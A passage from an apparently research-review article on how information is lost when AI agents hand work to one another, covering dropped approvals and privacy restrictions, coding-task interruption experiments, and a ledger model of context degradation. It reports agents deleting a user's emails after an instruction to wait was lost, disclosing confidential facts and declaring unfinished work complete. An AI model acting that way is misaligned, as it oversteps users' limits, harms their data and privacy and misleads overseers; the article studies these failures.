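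Someone who judged this system only by the executor's action would think the handoff had worked. Sun and colleagues found the same problem without any added check. In a separate test of 48 lightly summarised handoffs, the blocker had lost its force in a quarter, yet no executor took a forbidden action. To find such handoffs, a developer has to compare them with the source as well as test what the executor does.

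Even a perfectly repaired handoff can go out of date. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's work can outlast the conditions under which someone approved an action. A reviewer may withdraw an approval while a message waits in a queue. The reviewer may also grant one after the handoff, and an agent relying on the restored text would then wait for no reason. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that software should check critical actions against the current rules and permissions, not against an agent's memory of them.

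When an action needs an approval, the handoff should state that the approval is missing and where to find the permission record, so that every later agent knows to check it. The acting agent should then check the record just before it acts. Approvals are an easy case because the action plainly depends on them, but with other claims, someone first has to decide which are worth checking.

Developers can't assume that their software already makes this check. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the agent frameworks LangChain and LangGraph don't check an authorisation policy by default before running a tool. Human approval is available, but developers have to set it up.

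*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system than one that only shows the executor a lookup result. One agent copies each requirement word for word from the user's request and adds a rule that a program can check. Ordinary code then tests the final decision against these rules. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it, and if the repair fails too, the system refuses to act.

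In runs with the small model Qwen3-8B that included deliberate tampering, the code caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model given the same information caught 59.0 per cent. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues supplied a correct list of rules, no bad decisions got through, so the failures came from the agent that had extracted the rules.

When nobody was tampering, two other small models let through more bad decisions with the extra machinery than with an ordinary structured handoff (11.1 against 2.8 per cent for one, and 16.7 against 8.3 per cent for the other), although the study did not test whether these differences were significant. A program reliably enforces the rule it is given, even if that rule was extracted badly.

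### Facts that survive without their limits

An agent can usually check an approval against a record, but many limits on the use of information were only mentioned once in conversation and never recorded. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios about such limits for *Facts Without Rules*, in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each scenario mixes facts the next agent needs with sensitive details and phrases that restrict how those details may be used. For example, someone has an appointment with an immigration lawyer but wants the coordinator to know only that they are unavailable.

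Models summarised the scenarios in several formats, then again with limits of 40 and 25 words. A judge model scored each needed fact and each restriction as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The table gives the averages.

| Model | Restrictions, no hard limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Needed facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
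| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

In 25-word summaries, 25 to 39 per cent of the restrictions were missing entirely, depending on the model, while none of the needed facts were. Relabelling the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" made no consistent difference, which counts against the obvious explanation that models treat restrictions as background.

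The original conversations average only 29 words, far too short to need an agent to summarise them. However, the same pattern appeared in 493 longer agent traces from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. Restrictions scored 0.47 in free summaries of these traces and 0.28 in compressed ones, while needed facts stayed above 0.9.

Wang and colleagues then gave downstream agents a sensitive fact with different forms of restriction and counted how often they revealed it. With no restriction, GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6 and a plain statement that the fact was confidential to 2. "Use discretion" resembles the approval that became a formality, since the agent can see from it that something is sensitive but not what to do about it.

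Giving agents the original conversation didn't solve the problem either, because they didn't always act on the restrictions in it. Working from the raw conversation, which included the explicit restrictions, GPT-5-mini still revealed the secret in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. When they worked from a handoff with an explicit restriction, they revealed it in only 2 cases and 1 case, respectively. A stronger model leaked the secret from the raw conversation only once in 48 cases, so stronger models may not need as much help.

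The most reliable remedy was attaching a list of permitted recipients to each fact. With these lists, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked anything in 48 cases. But Wang and colleagues prepared the lists from the answer key. When they introduced errors into 30 per cent of these audience labels, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 15. When they reversed the permissions, the models leaked in 44 and 38 cases respectively. As in *Signed but Not Safe*, the difficult part is extracting the restriction correctly.

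Wang and colleagues also ran chains of three handoffs in which agents recalled only part of what had come before. The restrictions eroded further, but leaks sometimes became rarer because the agents had also forgotten the secret. A test that counted only leaks would have recorded this as an improvement.

### Evidence from less artificial tasks

Sun and colleagues' tasks are simpler than real office work. The permissions never change, and the executor chooses from a short list of actions. Each type of handoff has at most 20 tasks, and one model simulates the multihop compression by writing all the stages in a single response. The experiments can show that rewriting removes a constraint's force, but a company can't use them to estimate how often this will happen to its own agents.

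The problem appears to be common in real coding sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions in which an agent had summarised its own history, and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before the summary. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from its own files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. The study did not measure whether the agents then broke the dropped instructions.

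In 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting them anyway, as Windows Central recounts in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue thought the size of the inbox had triggered a summary that lost the instruction, but wasn't certain this was the only cause.

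*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary, but made unauthorised deletions in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after the summary, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. In Sun and colleagues' tests, restoring the blocker eliminated forbidden actions. The much weaker recovery here suggests that a less tightly scripted agent may not always obey a restored constraint.

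In a simpler test, Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that the model GLM-5.1 broke a company policy 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the policy was put back into the same summary. Chen also had three models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke policies in 7 per cent of cases when it used its own summaries and 53 per cent when it used DeepSeek's, so testing an agent only on its own summaries can make it look safer than it will be in a team of different models.

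Where the policy was stored also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when Chen gave the policy as an ordinary user instruction, but did not increase when Chen put it in the system message, which the software did not summarise.

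## Full logs and short notes in interrupted coding tasks

A lost approval or instruction can be put back into a handoff only if someone knows the summary left it out. A developer could avoid that problem by giving each agent everything the previous one saw instead of a summary. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for this in 2025. In a session described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), its co-founder Walden Yan advised developers to pass full agent traces, or records, to every agent in a system.

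In Yan's example, a main agent is building a clone of the video game Flappy Bird. It assigns a background with green pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first might produce something like a Mario level, and the second a bird from a different game, because each subagent has only the main agent's instructions, which don't mention the style.

Yan explains that agents make decisions in their work without stating them. An agent that picks a drawing style or a code library makes that choice for everyone who works on the program afterwards, but may not mention it. Sharing the main agent's trace helps, but subagents running at the same time still can't see each other's decisions. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each with full knowledge of the earlier work. On long jobs, the accumulated history overflows the context window, so Cognition trained a model to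 compress it into summaries.

Later measurements support the worry that parts won't fit together. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents features that were logically compatible but required changes to overlapping code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, around 50 per cent lower than a single agent building both features. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) describe a case much like Yan's. A main agent rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, which no agent had provided. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only an agent working alone passed.

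Parallel work can still help. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents raised scores on randomly drawn tasks by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. But on short bug fixes, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no gain for Codex and a fall from 83 to 59 per cent for Claude Code.

### Stopping one agent and starting another

Yan's advice about agents that work in sequence is easier to test, because an experimenter can stop one agent partway and vary what the next one receives. KC and Budathoki (2026) did this in *Handoff Debt* with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses held-out tests to check agents' fixes for reported bugs in real software projects.

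An agent running Qwen3.6-27B began each task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed an edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 handoffs. At each handoff, they froze the files and had four new agents separately continue from there, each with a different view of the earlier work. They did this with each of three downstream models, for a total of 2,172 runs.

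| View | What the downstream agent gets besides the task and the code | Median first prompt, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Repository only | Nothing | 7,200 |
| Raw trace | The upstream agent's record up to the interruption | 87,000 |
| Summary notes | An account in free prose | 9,800 |
| Structured notes | A form with fixed fields | 10,000 |

Software filled in some of the form, such as the changed files and the latest test command. The upstream model added the rest, including what it was still unsure of and what to do next. It wrote both kinds of note directly from the log, so the experiment does not include the summaries of summaries that caused most of the harm in the hidden-rule games.

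KC and Budathoki measured effort in events and prompt tokens. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens are all the tokens the model reads over the whole run, with the history counted again at each call.

| Downstream model | View | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 99 | 1,630,000 | 46.4% |
| | Raw trace | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
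| | Summary notes | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| | Structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Repository only | 49 | 738,000 | 42.5% |
| | Raw trace | 21 | 300,000 | 49.2% |
| | Summary notes | 33 | 319,000 | 44.2% |
| | Structured notes | 39 | 317,000 | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Repository only | 175 | 3,940,000 | 34.3% |
| | Raw trace | 73 | 1,660,000 | 49.2% |
| | Summary notes | 123 | 2,300,000 | 43.6% |
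| | Structured notes | 125 | 2,300,000 | 44.8% |

With only the files, Qwen solved 84 of the 181 handoffs and needed a median of 99 events. With the raw trace, it solved 95 and the median fell by 59 per cent to 41 events. Prompt tokens fell by half, even though the first prompt was twelve times as long.

### Why a longer first prompt can save tokens

Suppose the first prompt has $p$ tokens, each call adds $g$ tokens to the history, and the agent makes $n$ calls. The number of prompt tokens over the whole run is then

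$$np + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of carrying the handoff through the run. The second is the cost of what the agent finds out for itself, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

We can roughly estimate token use by assuming four characters per token and one call for every two events. Qwen with only the repository has $p = 1{,}800$ and $n = 50$. Setting $g$ to 1,250 gives 90,000 tokens for the first term and 1.53 million for the second, and their sum matches the measured median. With the raw trace, $p$ rises to about 22,000 and $n$ falls to 20, so the terms become 440,000 and about 240,000. Carrying the trace adds 350,000 tokens but avoids 1.3 million tokens of exploration. The predicted total of 680,000 is somewhat below the measured 811,000, but both are well below the repository-only total.

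The saving in money would usually be smaller, because most of these tokens are repeated text, which providers charge less for. Lyu and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached tokens.

Notes saved a similar number of tokens with a far shorter first prompt. For Qwen, they were the cheapest option overall, although the agent did slightly more work than with the trace. For Devstral, the trace was clearly cheaper because the agent made many more calls with notes.

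### Which gains in solved tasks are reliable

The reductions in effort are more consistent than the gains in solved tasks. The raw trace significantly improved the solved rate for all three models, with p-values of 0.035 for Qwen, 0.029 for Gemma and below 0.001 for Devstral. Notes of either kind made a significant difference to the solved rate only for Devstral.

KC and Budathoki did not correct for making nine such comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, would leave only Devstral's three results significant. Even this correction may be too lenient, because the tests treat the 181 handoffs as independent, although they come from only 75 tasks.

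The view mattered more after a failed test, at least for two of the models. These are the solved rates when the upstream agent had seen a test fail and made one more edit:

| Downstream model | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.5% | 48.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemma | 38.7% | 45.2% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Devstral | 19.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 35.5% |

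With the raw trace, Qwen gained 12.9 percentage points in this group, compared with 1.3 when the interruption came right after the first edit. This group has only 31 handoffs, so Qwen's gain amounts to four tasks and Devstral's 19.4-point gain to six. Gemma gained about as much from the trace here as elsewhere, and did worse with summary notes than with nothing.

### What the code alone cannot tell the next agent

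Code is a source, and an agent that takes over a repository can read all of it, but the code shows only what the program does now. In the repository-only runs, the downstream agent had to open the changed files and rerun the tests to work out what the earlier agent had tried, why it had changed a particular line and which test had failed. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort handoff debt.

A summary of a failed experiment can save the agent from repeating it, and the code lets the agent check whether the summary is right. Sending an agent back to the source helps only if that source contains the fact in question, which for a discarded attempt means the record of the attempt.

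Without an account of the work, agents also damaged code that was already correct. In 61 handoffs, the upstream agent had fixed the fault before the interruption. Devstral kept the fix intact in 47 of these with only the repository, and in 60 with summary notes. The 13-task difference makes up most of the 17 tasks it gained overall from summary notes, so the notes helped it more to preserve correct fixes than to finish incomplete work.

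The opposite mistake is also common. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which an agent had submitted its work as complete but the hidden tests still failed. It gave five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, the original request and the flawed work, but no history. On the repository tasks, the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from untouched code. In 58.9 to 88.2 per cent of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

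The models inspected the inherited changes in every run. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without editing a file. This submission failed 11 tests, all of which the model had passed when it started from untouched code.

A note from the upstream agent might not have helped, because that agent also thought the work was finished. The downstream agent had the original request and needed to compare the code with it. Li, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose only failed submissions, so their figures show how badly a handoff can go but don't measure the effect of an average one.

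### When one model is much stronger than the other

KC and Budathoki used models of roughly similar size. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap model and a much stronger one partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their "tax" is the combined penalty in quality and cost, not just the damage done by summarising. The second model always kept the edited files, and received either the full record, a summary by the first model, or no history. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

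| Switch | Full record | Summary | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

Without the other model's history, the stronger model did its best and the weaker model its worst. For the Claude pair, handing Haiku's full record to Opus cost $1.61 per task. Throwing away Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work, and solved 79.2 per cent of the tasks.

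This is hard to reconcile with a general rule to share full traces. A trace contains its author's mistakes as well as its evidence, and a capable reader may repeat those mistakes. Letta (2025) had already described errors in the action history as "context pollution" after testing how agents recover from failed attempts. The results fit those for Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks with the repository alone and gained the most from Qwen's trace.

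Starting with an empty conversation can help even when the model stays the same. Lyu and colleagues took programs that a single agent had been building for 8 to 12 hours. They had one agent resume its old conversation, which the software had been compacting, and another start with an empty one. The fresh agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but it ended clearly ahead in only one. In that one, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, while the fresh agent read the notes and the manual and tested the program more widely.

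### Notes as evidence to check

KC and Budathoki's prompt told every downstream agent to treat handoff details as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and to check important claims against the repository. The original task remained the authority on what the user wanted. Every run included these instructions, so the experiment didn't measure how much they helped. Even with them, some agents accepted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and kept working from it.

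No format was best in every task. In one task, only the agent with the raw trace succeeded. In another, only the agent with the structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished fix. In a third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent using them failed, while the agents with the trace or the prose summary succeeded.

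*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for structured notes over prose summaries. In 739 synthetic tasks about conversations, tool use and reported file work, GPT-5.4 met every requirement 57.9 per cent of the time with the full history, 52.1 per cent with structured notes and 42.8 per cent with a prose summary. The older GPT-4.1 wrote both the notes and the summaries, and some of the summaries were cut short to fit a length limit.

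GPT-5.4's rate rose to 85.3 per cent when it received the correct current state of the task directly. It could have worked out that state from the full history, but it often failed to. A note can therefore be more useful than the record it came from, if its writer has correctly worked out the current state.

### Limits of the interruption experiment

The three models that KC and Budathoki tested have 24 to 31 billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones. Stronger models might need less help to reconstruct earlier work, or might be more easily misled by a weak predecessor's log. All the runs used the same agent runtime, modelled on the open-source system OpenHands.

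In the main study, KC and Budathoki ran each view only once per handoff. When they repeated 40 of Qwen's handoffs three times, the trace and the notes still cut events by 43 to 59 per cent. They also tried each of the three models as the upstream agent, and the trace reduced events in all nine pairings.

The token totals don't include the tokens used to write the notes. That probably matters little, since reading a typical log once takes about 20,000 tokens and the notes saved at least 400,000.

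The length of the tasks is a more serious limitation. They come from difficulty bands of 15 minutes to four hours, and even the longest first prompt, at 471,000 characters, would fit in a current context window. The raw trace therefore probably suffered little from the overflow that Yan described or from the drop in accuracy that models show with long contexts. On a job lasting days, a developer could not simply paste in the log. The obvious alternative is to give the agent a short note and a log it can search for anything the note leaves out, but none of the four views included both.

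## Ledger reconciliation, where a short note beats the full history

On a job much longer than KC and Budathoki's coding tasks, the log itself may lower an agent's accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Two groups have proved that a single agent with all the information does at least as well as agents that pass messages, provided it makes full use of its context. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) dropped that condition, calculated when a chain of agents working from short notes should outperform a single agent, and tested the calculation on a bookkeeping task.

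### Proofs in favour of a single agent

Tran and Kiela's proof in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses the data processing inequality. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved a more general version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. It covers teams with any layout in which messages never loop back, even if an agent in the middle has evidence of its own, such as a tool output. An ideal decision-maker with all the evidence still does at least as well as the team.

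Ao and colleagues also calculated what the messages cost. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $H$ the full information and $M$ the message that reaches the last agent. The agent gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Compared with an agent that has $H$, the lowest expected loss rises by

$$I(Y;H \mid M),$$

the information about the answer that the message leaves out, which was also the limit on what re-grounding could recover in the drug example. Along a chain of agents, each handoff adds its own term and no term is negative. Giving the last agent $H$ again removes the whole loss, if that agent is an ideal reader.

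They illustrated the loss with 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 per cent correctly when it saw them directly. In relays where only the first agent saw the question, accuracy was 41.2 per cent with two agents, 43.5 per cent with three and 22.5 per cent with five. Guessing would give 25 per cent. These handoffs were unusually harsh. In the three-agent relay, the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it, and was not instructed to copy out the question or the options. On a set of 50 questions, accuracy was 75.2 per cent when the first agent passed on a probability for each option and 58.1 per cent when it passed on prose.

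Real models make imperfect use of what they read. *PACE* (2026) notes that Tran and Kiela's bound applies only if both systems have the same total budget of reasoning tokens and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. Messages can also be imperfect. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two replies that both contain the information needed to choose the right action, but one is easier for the receiving agent to use.

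Tran and Kiela tested their own condition. On questions that require several linked facts, with 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8 per cent and teams working in sequence averaged 37.9 per cent. They then damaged the context of one small model. The team did better than the single agent when they replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the single agent still did better when they only added irrelevant sentences. The history of a long job is mostly intact, so random damage doesn't represent it well. The tests also don't show how long a job has to be before a team is worth using.

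### Measuring context and handoffs in the same unit

Anchan and Sen treat a task as a chain of $L$ steps, each of which is one call to a model with a fixed thinking budget. A step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$ when the model has $c$ tokens in front of it. The context degradation curve is the graph of this failure rate against $c$. They convert each failure rate into a log-loss,

$$g(c) = -\log(1-\varepsilon(c)).$$

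If the steps fail independently and the task needs all of them, the chance of success is $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the sum of the steps' log-losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When a step's failure rate is small, its log-loss is nearly the same number. For example, a 5 per cent failure rate gives a log-loss of about 0.051 nats.

The handoff tax $h$ has the same unit. To measure it, an experimenter runs the same few steps twice, once from the full history and once from a note. The note gives the agent less to read, which should help by an amount that the curve predicts. The tax is the rest of the difference:

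$$h = G_{\text{note}} - G_{\text{history}} + (\text{predicted benefit of the shorter context}).$$

A note can therefore beat the history and still have a positive tax, if it helps less than the shorter context alone should have.

Anchan and Sen assume that $h$ is never negative. This seems reasonable for a note that only leaves things out, but less certain for one that includes work the reader would otherwise have to do. In the takeover tests, GPT-5.4 did far better with the correct current state than with the full history, and the shorter context may not explain all of the gain.

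### When handing off starts to pay

Suppose log-loss rises linearly with context length, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$, so each extra token in context adds $\lambda$ nats per step. The task statement has $c_0$ tokens, each step adds $k$ more, and a note has $s$ tokens. In the simplest chain, each agent does one step and then hands off.

At step $t$, the single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in front of it. A fresh agent has the task statement, a note and the new material, which come to $c_0 + s + k$. The shorter context saves the fresh agent

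$$\lambda\,[k(t-1) - s]$$

nats, but the handoff costs it $h$. Both systems do the first step in the same way, so the chain's total advantage is the sum from step 2 to step $L$:

$$D(L) = \sum_{t=2}^{L}\left[\lambda k(t-1) - \lambda s - h\right] = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

This is positive when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible values rather than measuring them: $c_0 = 1{,}000$, $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$, $g_0 = 0.002$ and $h = 0.02$. Each transaction adds $\lambda k = 0.002$ nats to the penalty at every later step, and the note adds $\lambda s = 0.0015$. The threshold is $2 \times 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5$, so the chain does better starting at 22 transactions.

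Handoffs start to produce a net saving earlier than that, from the twelfth transaction on. But the first ten handoffs produced a net loss, and the chain needs another ten transactions to recover it.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. A handoff tax of 0.05 raises it from 22 to 52. A better model with a slope $\lambda$ one tenth as steep would raise it to 202. With a flat curve, there is no threshold, and the single agent does at least as well at every length. The proofs by Tran and Kiela and by Ao and colleagues describe this case.

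Handing off after every transaction is also wasteful. On a long task with a straight-line curve, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}},$$

which is about 4.5 here. With 100 transactions, the formulas give a single agent about one chance in 50,000 of getting everything right. A chain that hands off after every transaction succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and one that hands off after every five succeeds 16 per cent of the time. If the curve levels off instead of rising forever, a handoff after every step may never pay, even though less frequent handoffs do. In one such example, handing off every two steps wins at every length from 28 steps.

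### How long a summary should be

A longer note loses less information, so $h$ falls as $s$ grows, but the fresh agent also has more to read. Its cost per step, apart from terms that don't depend on the note, is $\lambda s + h(s)$. One more token adds $\lambda$ and saves $-h'(s)$, so the best length is where the two are equal:

$$-h'(s) = \lambda.$$

The rule assumes that each extra token is worth less than the one before. It can fail if a note is useless until it is long enough to include some crucial fact, because several lengths may then be at least as good as any slightly shorter or longer one. If each agent does $m$ steps from the same note, it reads every token $m$ times, so the right-hand side becomes $m\lambda$.

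A model that performs poorly on long contexts should therefore get shorter notes than one that handles them well, and a fixed instruction such as "cut the history to a tenth" will suit some models better than others. In *TeamGym* (2026), a test of team decisions, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, and 256 tokens gave no further improvement. Lengthening Liu's notes in the hidden-rule games also stopped helping after a certain point. Both results are consistent with extra tokens losing their value, but neither confirms the rule's other prediction, that a long note does worse than a medium one.

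### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then built the ledger task and ran it with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the agent must report the new balance after every transaction. For deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds (which set money aside), the agent needs only the current balance and the transaction. A release returns the money from a hold, and a reversal undoes a deposit or withdrawal. Releases and reversals give only the identifier of a transaction 3 to 12 steps earlier, so the agent has to find the amount in its context. Irrelevant memo lines bring each transaction to about 400 tokens.

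The single agent works through the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the chain, each agent handles five transactions and then writes a note with the balance, every open hold, and the identifiers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. The next agent starts from that note.

Over 17,000 steps, the single agent's failure rate rose steeply as its context grew. A step counted as correct if the balance changed by the right amount, so an old error in the balance did not automatically count against later steps.

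| Tokens in context | Steps that failed |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% |

Length accounts for only part of the last figure. A fee is a percentage of the balance, so once the balance is wrong, later fees are usually wrong too. Without fee steps, the failure rate in the longest contexts is 68.2 per cent. The model also had a limit of 512 tokens for thinking and answering at each step. Also excluding the calls that hit this limit lowers the rate to 59.9 per cent.

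To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen had an agent process twelve transactions in each of 100 other ledgers. They then ran the next five transactions twice, once from the full history and once from a note. With fees excluded, the agents failed 5.2 per cent of steps when given the history, with an average of 6,200 tokens in context. With notes of 137, 183 and 255 tokens, they failed 3.2, 2.0 and 1.8 per cent of steps, respectively.

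The handoff loss was therefore negative, meaning that the agents did better with a note than with the full record. For the 183-token note, the improvement was about 0.146 nats over the five transactions. The curve predicted an improvement of 0.172 from the shorter context alone, so the shortfall was 0.026. One of the 100 notes also had the wrong balance, which adds 0.010, for a total shortfall of 0.036 nats per handoff.

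A ledger with 100 transactions has 19 handoffs. At 0.036 nats each, they would together halve the chance of success, even if the agents did everything else perfectly.

The measured taxes also suggest that the notes were too short. The total tax fell from 0.036 nats at 183 tokens to 0.015 at 255, or about 0.0003 nats per extra token. Reading an extra token at five successive steps adds only 0.00004 nats at the low-load slope of about 0.000008. A longer note would therefore have been worth it under the rule for the best length, although the taxes are too uncertain to say how much longer.

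From the curve and the tax, Anchan and Sen predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at 10 transactions. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

| Transactions | Final balance correct, single agent | Final balance correct, chain | Tokens generated, single agent | Tokens generated, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
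| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The chain did better at all three lengths, though its lead at 20 transactions was only just significant (p = 0.049). The predictions were for a different measure, which ignored fee steps but required every other step to be correct and every note to pass on the balance unchanged. On that measure, both systems' success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions.

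### What fewer prompt tokens save

At 100 transactions, the single agent read 2.0 million prompt tokens per ledger and the chain read 0.2 million. As in the coding tasks, the single agent's total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the chain's grows linearly.

The difference in cost can be much smaller, as with the coding logs, because providers charge less for repeated text. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a 98 per cent discount on cached input. Without caching, the input for one ledger would cost about $16 for the single agent and $1.60 for the chain. If the provider caches all the repeated text at no extra charge, the input costs about 64 cents for the single agent and 40 cents for the chain. Each system also generates about 40 cents' worth of output, so the chain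 cuts the total bill by only about a fifth. With prices like these, accuracy is a better reason than cost to shorten the context.

### Weak points in the result

The uncertainty is large compared with the handoff tax. The 95 per cent interval for the total tax runs from −0.10 to 0.18 nats, so the experiment can't show that the notes lost anything. The predicted crossover ranges from 6 to 27 transactions, which includes the shortest ledger that Anchan and Sen tested. They tested no ledgers on the side of the crossover where the single agent should win, which would have been a more demanding test of the formula. They also decided how to calculate the predictions only after all the runs were complete.

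The 512-token limit on thinking may have favoured the chain. The single agent thought for longer as its context grew, and 5.1 per cent of its calls hit the limit, compared with 0.13 per cent of the chain's. When Anchan and Sen excluded every ledger in which either system hit the limit, the chain was still ahead at each length, but only 12 of the 100 pairs remained at 100 transactions. The chain could also use extra tokens for its notes, on top of the thinking budget, so it generated twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions.

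In an earlier pilot, the same model did arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose. It got 5.5 per cent of the answers wrong with no prose and 6.0 per cent with the most. But it followed a formatting instruction at the very start of the context less reliably, leaving out the required answer line in none of the shortest prompts and 25.5 per cent of the longest. The pilot ran on different software, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the ledger's. Still, the results suggest that length does most harm when the agent has to use something far back in its context. Repeating the instruction next to the question might have fixed the formatting.

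The ledger's history also contained the agent's own mistakes. Anchan and Sen cite earlier work in which errors in the context made further errors more likely, and their curve reflects both this effect and the effect of length. Part of the benefit of a fresh start may therefore come from removing the mistakes, as in the coding tasks where a strong model did best without a weaker model's history.

### How newer models cope with long contexts

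A model with 20 billion parameters and little reasoning is far from the best available, and a flatter curve would push the crossover to longer tasks. Larger models still get worse as inputs get longer. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' overall scores for lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3 per cent lower than their scores for lengths up to 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

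The average partly reflects the size of each model's context window, because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any input that was too long for a model. Scores also depended on the task. When the tests included inputs of up to a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in its prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. Many models' scores fell less on code understanding than on retrieval. An agent that needs to find one old transaction is doing retrieval, so the average may understate how hard that search is.

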